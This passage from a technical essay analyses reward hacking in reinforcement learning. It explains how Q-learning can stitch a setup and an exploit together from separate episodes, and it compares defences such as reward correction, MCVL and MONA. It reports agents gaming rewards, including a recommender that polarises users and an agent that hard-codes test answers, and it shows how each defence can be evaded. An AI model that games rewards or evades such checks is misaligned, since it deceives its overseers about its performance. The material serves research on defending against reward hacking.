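Kasirzadeh and Evans give a Q-learning example. In their simulation, a system recommends thirty political articles to a user, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user becomes more likely to click on left-wing ones later, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. The system doesn't observe the user's opinions. Its state consists of six numbers: for each source, how many articles it has recommended and how many of those the user has clicked.

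With a left-wing user, the learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of an episode identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and it did not try this with centrists because it had no way to polarise them. The same pattern appeared with types of user not seen in training, and Kasirzadeh and Evans found it consistently when they retrained the system.

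This is a setup followed by an exploit, learned by bootstrapping from sampled experience. There are also many states where separate episodes can meet, because the state doesn't record the order of events. Five articles from each source can be recommended in 756,756 different orders, all with the same recommendation counts. If the clicks also match, Q-learning can combine the beginning of one episode with the end of another.

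Whether the search would find a complete exploit depends on how strictly the investigator defines one. If the system recommends at random, more than 99% of episodes with a left-wing user contain at least one right-wing article in the first half and at least one left-wing article in the second. If that counts as an exploit, the data contain it from the start. But random recommendations would produce seven right-wing articles followed immediately by fifteen left-wing ones only about once in 31 billion attempts. Q-learning may have built this longer sequence by joining pieces of many weaker exploits, or it may have gradually improved the policy using new episodes that the policy itself generated.

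Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether the system would learn to tamper at all, and they chose a lookup table because Q-learning with a table provably converges on the best policy. They compared the result with random recommendations and with a simple baseline that samples all three sources for ten articles and then sticks with the most successful one. The baseline earned a similar number of clicks, so tampering wasn't necessary for a good score. Testing whether joining episodes played a part would require training a Monte Carlo learner on the same data and then repeating the Q-learning run with the order of recommendations added to the state.

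Accounts of incidents outside the laboratory rarely allow even this much analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, mostly covers events between 7 and 13 July. Agents' behavior during an evaluation isn't enough on its own to show which training updates led to it.

### An experiment that could isolate a stitched exploit

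No published experiment seems to have isolated a stitched exploit, though this is based on a few preprint searches, not a systematic review. The camera grid would be a convenient environment for such an experiment. Its code is public, and Heath has repackaged it as an ordinary Python project. With two boxes, it has fewer than 2,000 possible layouts, so a lookup table would be enough for a first attempt.

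The main change would be to start half the episodes with a box already in front of the camera and the other half as they start now. A scripted robot would collect the data. From ordinary starts, it would sometimes deliver one box and sometimes block the camera and then idle. From blocked starts, it would sometimes push in both boxes. The experimenter should script the idling rather than delete episodes with complete exploits afterwards, because deleting episodes by their outcome would distort the average returns.

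Q-learning and a Monte Carlo method would then train on the same fixed episodes, and the experimenter would test both from ordinary starts. If the reasoning from the twenty episodes applies here, only Q-learning should block the camera and score twice. It should stop doing so when the state includes a label that separates the blocked starts from the rest. The Monte Carlo learner should learn the exploit once the script completes it often enough from ordinary starts. The experimenter could then replace the table with neural networks and increase the size of the critic to see whether the Monte Carlo learner begins to find the exploit without those complete examples.

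## Preventing the combination during training

In the camera example, Q-learning values blocking the camera at −0.1 plus the best value at J. Engineers can stop the robot from preferring this to pushing in one box by bringing the best value at J below 1.1 or by stopping that value from reaching S. Filtering the data and correcting the reward both lower the value at J, while discounting, myopic training and complete returns limit how much of that value reaches S.

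### Filtering the data

Deleting every episode that contains the whole exploit doesn't prevent the combination, because none of the twenty episodes contains it. Blocking keeps its value of 1.9. The filter would stop a Monte Carlo learner that was still collecting episodes from learning the exploit, because that learner needs twelve complete exploits and the filter would delete each one.

Filtering for undeserved rewards works better. Intended behaviour never earns more than 1, so a rule that deletes any transition with a higher reward removes the double push at J, and the value of blocking falls to −0.1. The engineers can do this without knowing that blocking the camera is a setup, but they must catch every copy of the faulty transition, since one is enough for Q-learning to learn the exploit. If the filter missed 1% of a thousand copies, about ten would remain.

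Deletion also leaves a gap in the data. In a lookup table, the deleted action keeps its initial value of 0. A neural network instead estimates the value from similar actions, including other pushes that have earned rewards. If its estimate for the double push exceeds 1.1, the robot will still block the camera. If the robot is still collecting episodes, the next one that starts at J may add the transition again, so the filter has to run throughout training.

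### Correcting the reward

Correcting the reward leaves all twenty episodes in the training data. In the camera grid, Farquhar and colleagues define the intended reward as 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. The double push then earns 0, which lowers the value of blocking to −0.1. A network also gets a training example of the double push earning 0, so it no longer has to extrapolate the value.

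A milder correction would be to reward only the first box. The double push would then earn 1 and blocking would be worth 0.9, so the robot would still prefer to push in one box, but by a margin of only 0.1. Value errors could easily reverse that preference. Whichever correction they choose, the engineers have to apply it to stored transitions as well as new ones. Otherwise, an old reward of 2 would stay in a fixed dataset throughout training.

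Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of repair "patching" and say it assumes that someone will notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and be able to replace the agent before it does serious harm. Engineers may be able to notice a stitched exploit early, because the faulty reward is in the data before the agent has carried out the whole plan. But the reward may look deserved. In the earlier example of a coding agent, the broken program passed every test that still ran, so a reviewer who saw only the score would have had no reason to question it.

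Penalising the setup instead would require a penalty above 0.9 for blocking the camera. The engineers would have to know about the setup, and the agent might find another that the penalty doesn't cover. In the loan experiment, the penalty for mentioning nationality didn't stop the model from conveying it through the tone of its summaries.

### Forecasting the effect of a new transition

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, automate the decision about which transitions to keep. Their method, MCVL, wraps around a learner that bootstraps from stored experience. It works as follows:

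1. The engineers supply a seed dataset without hacks. The learner uses it to train a value function and a separate reward model, which predicts the reward for an action in a state.
2. When a new transition arrives, MCVL compares its reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two are close, the transition goes into the replay buffer as usual.
3. If they differ, MCVL makes two copies of the learner. It trains one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new transition, with the same number of updates.
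4. It runs both resulting policies from the starting states, in the environment or a model of it. It scores each run by adding up the predicted rewards over n steps and then adding the estimated value of the last state and action, with the usual discounting. The reward model and value function stay frozen during the comparison.
5. If the copy trained with the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise MCVL discards it and resets the environment.

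Suppose the seed data are the nineteen episodes that start at S, and the agent then makes the double push at J and receives a reward of 2. The reward model was trained only on rewards of 1 for pushing, so suppose it predicts 1. The difference triggers a forecast. A copy trained without the new transition pushes in one box and scores 1. A copy trained with it blocks the camera and then pushes in both boxes, which the frozen reward model scores at −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. MCVL therefore rejects the transition, and blocking stays at −0.1.

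The forecast has to be long enough for value to propagate back to the setup, which took a second sweep through the twenty episodes. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing policies before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking. Their gridworld experiments used between 500 and 7,500 updates per forecast, depending on the task.

### How a stitched exploit could get past the check

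The result for the camera depends on what the reward model predicts. If the model has learned that each box earns 1, it will predict 2 for the double push, so MCVL will find no discrepancy and accept the transition without a forecast. This is a realistic risk in the original grid, where both boxes earn the same reward. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that MCVL can't reject behaviour its reward model already rates highly.

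The order of the data matters too. Suppose the double push arrives before the robot has ever blocked the camera. Neither forecast contains a route from S to J, so both policies push in one box, the scores tie and MCVL accepts the transition. When the robot later blocks the camera for the first time, it receives the expected reward of −0.1, which doesn't trigger a check. Q-learning can then join blocking the camera to the double push. Checking every transition wouldn't help, because by then the reward model has trained on the double push and predicts 2 for it.

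Opryshko and colleagues saw a related failure in preliminary experiments. After MCVL had rejected one hacking transition, it sometimes accepted another from the same episode because nothing in the buffer connected the second transition to the starting state. They now reset the environment after every rejection. This fixes the problem within an episode, but not for episodes that start at J.

Such episodes can also distort the scores. Suppose MCVL runs some of its comparisons from J, where the copy trained without the double push idles and gets 0, while the other copy gets a predicted reward of 1. Accepting the transition lowers the score by 0.1 on each run from S and raises it by 1 on each run from J. MCVL therefore accepts the transition if at least one run in eleven starts at J.

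### What the MCVL experiments found

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on seven tasks with ten random seeds each. They compared it with its base learner (Double DQN in the gridworlds and TD3 in the control tasks) and with an "Oracle" agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Source of the faulty reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but using it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way |
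| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut costs points only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in a small region for 15 steps pays +50 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard contact with the ground at speed inflates a sensor reading |
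| HalfCheetah (running robot) | A low front end at speed inflates a sensor reading |

The base learners hacked the reward, while MCVL's true performance was comparable to the Oracle's in every task. Rocks and Diamonds is the closest task to the camera example. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but it can also flip a switch so that each rock wrongly gives a reward of +10. MCVL rejected the transitions that rewarded rocks because its reward model had learned from the seed data that rocks have negative reward. The experiment shows MCVL preventing a strategy in which the agent first sets up an exploit and then uses it. It doesn't show that the base learner had combined those steps from separate episodes, because the agents gathered their own experience.

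Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did nearly as well as MCVL. They froze the reward model after the initial training, trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards, and accepted every transition. The agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, including Rocks and Diamonds. In Absent Supervisor, performance collapsed without the check, which is the clearest evidence that the forecasts help. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when the scoring used a model of the environment that stayed accurate despite the bucket, so the two methods aren't comparable there.

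The forecasts also let MCVL accept surprising but legitimate rewards. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the +5 didn't interfere with the task, MCVL rejected nothing and learned the best policy. A rule that discarded every surprising reward did worse in the standard version because it also threw away useful data.

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for the decision in step 5. If the score of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With an exact model of the environment and enough scoring runs,

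ε ≤ ε(R) × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + ε(Q) × γⁿ

where ε(R) and ε(Q) are the largest errors in the reward model and the value function. Under the intended reward, the camera exploit returns −0.1 instead of 1, a loss of 1.1, so the guarantee covers it only if ε is below 0.55. Most of the gridworld experiments used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. With those settings, a reward model that is off by 0.05 allows an ε of 0.79 even if the value function is perfect. Opryshko and colleagues expect MCVL to do better than the bound in practice, since both forecasts share many of the same errors. The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up over many accepted transitions.

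The need for seed data is a more serious limitation. Without this data, MCVL did no better than its base learner in Box Moving. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues built safe versions with the hack removed, which engineers can do only if they already know roughly what the hack is. For the control tasks, data from random behaviour was enough because random actions rarely triggered the faulty rewards. MCVL's extra computation also made training on the control tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

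Another common defence is to penalise an agent for moving away from a trusted policy. In the camera example, the exploit is worth 0.9 more than pushing in one box, so the penalty for adopting it must exceed 0.9 to deter it. That penalty would also prevent any legitimate improvement that differed as much from the trusted policy but was worth less than 0.9. Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty strength that would favour the Oracle's policy over both the hack and the original safe policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, they found none for any of the ten seeds.

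### Discounting later rewards

A discount factor below 1 makes a distant exploit less attractive. Suppose the robot blocks the camera at a cost of 0.1 and collects the reward of 2 after k further steps, while pushing in one box would earn 1 immediately. Blocking is the better choice when

−0.1 + 2γᵏ > 1, which means γᵏ > 0.55

With γ at 0.99, blocking keeps its advantage when the reward is up to 59 steps away. Lowering γ to 0.95 reduces the limit to 11 steps, and lowering it to 0.9 reduces it to 5. When the reward comes on the next step, blocking loses its advantage only if γ is 0.55 or lower.

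Discounting affects legitimate plans in the same way. If a robot chooses a reward of 1 now over a faulty reward of 2 that is sixty steps away, it will also choose the 1 over a deserved reward of 2 at the same distance. Engineers who want an agent to complete long tasks therefore can't rely on discounting to prevent long exploits.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues go further and remove later rewards from the training target altogether. To help the agent plan, they add an approval reward, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They call the method myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. The two objectives are:

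Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximise r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. To use MONA with a policy-gradient method, engineers split each episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train as usual.

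In the camera example, the score for blocking is now −0.1 plus the overseer's approval. The target doesn't include the value at J, so that value can't affect the scores at S. Pushing in one box ends the episode and needs no approval for later usefulness, so it scores 1. If the overseer sees no use in blocking and gives it 0 approval, blocking scores −0.1 and the robot pushes in one box. That score would stay the same even if the data contained a thousand complete exploits. Monte Carlo learning removes estimates of later rewards but still counts the later rewards the agent observes, whereas MONA removes both.

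MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. A robot that starts at J still exploits the fault, because the double push earns 2 immediately. Farquhar and colleagues report in a blog post about the paper that their agent sometimes hard-coded the expected answers in the test-writing task. MONA's protection therefore depends on how much the engineers count as one step. If they treated blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes as one step, its immediate reward would be 1.9 and MONA would not prevent it.

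The paper supports the argument with a theorem about incentives, based on a causal influence diagram in which arrows lead from each event to the events it affects. An agent has an incentive to control an event if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that event, to something that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state and reward. With MONA, they run only through the state and rewards of the current step, so the agent has no incentive to prepare for later rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

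The theorem doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. Each step of the hack might happen to look good to the overseer, or the agent might have goals that didn't come from the reward. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA that counts rewards for the next M steps. An agent trained this way can find a hack longer than M steps if setting up the hack happens to earn a reward within that horizon.

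In the two language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same step-by-step feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps. In the test-writing task, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the observed reward but wrote better code according to separate tests. In the loan task, the MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

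MONA can also remove a hack that an agent has already learned. In the camera grid, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always hacked, and MONA trained it to push in one box in about as many training steps as learning this from scratch. The policy already hacked at the start, so a lack of exploration can't explain why it stopped. This supports the claim that MONA works by changing what training reinforces.

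### How approval can bring the exploit back

The benefit disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each episode from the agent's summary and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model used that information in its decisions.

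In the camera example, if a frozen policy continues from J and the overseer uses the policy's average return as approval, the approval is just an estimate of J's value. The table gives the result for several kinds of approval.

| Source of the approval for blocking | Approval | Score for blocking | Choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer who sees no use in it | 0 | −0.1 | push one box |
| A frozen policy that idles at J nine times in ten | 0.2 | 0.1 | push one box |
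| A frozen policy that pushes in both boxes nine times in ten | 1.8 | 1.7 | block the camera |
| The best possible return under the faulty reward | 2 | 1.9 | block the camera |

The last row also clarifies the paper's theorem that MONA finds the optimal policy if the approval equals the expected later return under an optimal policy. Under that condition, myopic training doesn't have to make an agent less capable. But if the overseer calculates that return with the faulty reward, the optimal policy is the exploit.

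Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers predict whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. The researchers expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. A prediction market would allow more ambitious plans, but traders might foresee the undeserved reward and bid up an action that leads to it. At the other extreme, the agent finishes the episode and its actual return is used as the approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

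MONA's main drawback is that it gives up good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. In 2025 they recommended that developers rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and save MONA for more capable ones, or for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

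### Replications and criticism of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. No full independent replication seems to exist yet. Heath confirms from the released results that MONA agents trained with PPO performed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time and never hacked. However, their approval was calculated from a policy already known to be good.

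Heath then replaced this ideal approval with a learned one, since real overseers won't have a perfect policy to consult. One classifier predicted the probability of intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best run had no hacking, but the robot performed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, and most settings had only one seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

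One reader of the blog post raised a similar doubt, asking whether the agent would learn to impress its judges instead of doing useful work. The reply was that an overseer who sees the task's history would probably correct occasional mistakes, and that for agents operating a computer it would be sensible to show the overseer the immediate result of each action. In the camera example, the overseer would then see the box in front of the camera before deciding whether to approve.

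Another reader asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself. The researchers replied that true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks, so the agent improved on its starting point. They conceded that this is weaker evidence in the test-writing task, because they had told the agent, but not the overseer, to be a bad programmer. They didn't test an overseer that chose the actions. They also agreed that the method needs testing on tasks not selected for being easy to hack, to see how much it reduces performance.

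### Switching to complete returns

Engineers could instead keep full-length training and stop bootstrapping. When values are computed from complete returns, blocking is worth −0.1 in the twenty episodes, and a return-conditioned policy conditioned on a return of 1 pushes in one box. Both results hold only while the data contain no complete exploit. The Monte Carlo learner, which averages returns, switches to the exploit after twelve complete examples, and a return-conditioned method can copy it from a single example.

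Neural networks can also join episodes without bootstrapping, as RvS and some of the Monte Carlo learners in the box-moving tests did. Switching to complete returns therefore removes the most direct way to learn a stitched exploit, but a network could still learn one without bootstrapping.

The switch can also greatly reduce performance, as it did for the phone-operating agents in the Digi-Q experiments. It makes most sense when the dataset is fixed and someone has searched it for complete exploits, and when the legitimate task doesn't require joining episodes.

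### Choosing a measure

If the engineers can identify the faulty reward, they should correct it first, because this works for every learning method and also protects episodes that start at J. MONA is more useful when nobody can recognise a bad outcome but an overseer can still judge single actions. The two work well together because MONA alone leaves the exploit at J in place.

| Measure | Value of blocking in the example | What it blocks | What it misses | Main cost |
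|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete complete exploits | 1.9 | Repetition of exploits the agent has already performed | Stitched exploits | Searching every episode |
| Delete transitions with faulty rewards | −0.1 | Stitched and complete exploits, if it finds every copy | Rewards that look deserved, and a network's guesses about deleted actions | Lost data |
| Correct the reward | −0.1, or 0.9 if only the first box counts | Any exploit of the corrected fault | Faults that nobody has noticed | Finding the fault and relabelling old data |
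| MCVL | −0.1 if it rejects the double push | Surprising rewards that would lead to lower-scoring behaviour | Rewards its model already expects, and exploit segments that arrive before the setup | Hack-free seed data and slower training |
| Discount of 0.99 | 1.88 if the reward comes one step later | Exploits at least 60 steps away | Nearer exploits | Distant legitimate goals |
| MONA | −0.1 plus approval | Setups that pay off only through later rewards | Single-step exploits, and setups the overseer approves | A competent overseer and the loss of good but surprising plans |
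| Complete returns | −0.1 | Joining by bootstrapping | Complete exploits, and joining by generalisation | Noisier estimates |
| Return conditioning | None learned | Joining by bootstrapping, if the labels are real returns | Complete exploits, and joining by generalisation | Weaker results on tasks that need stitching |
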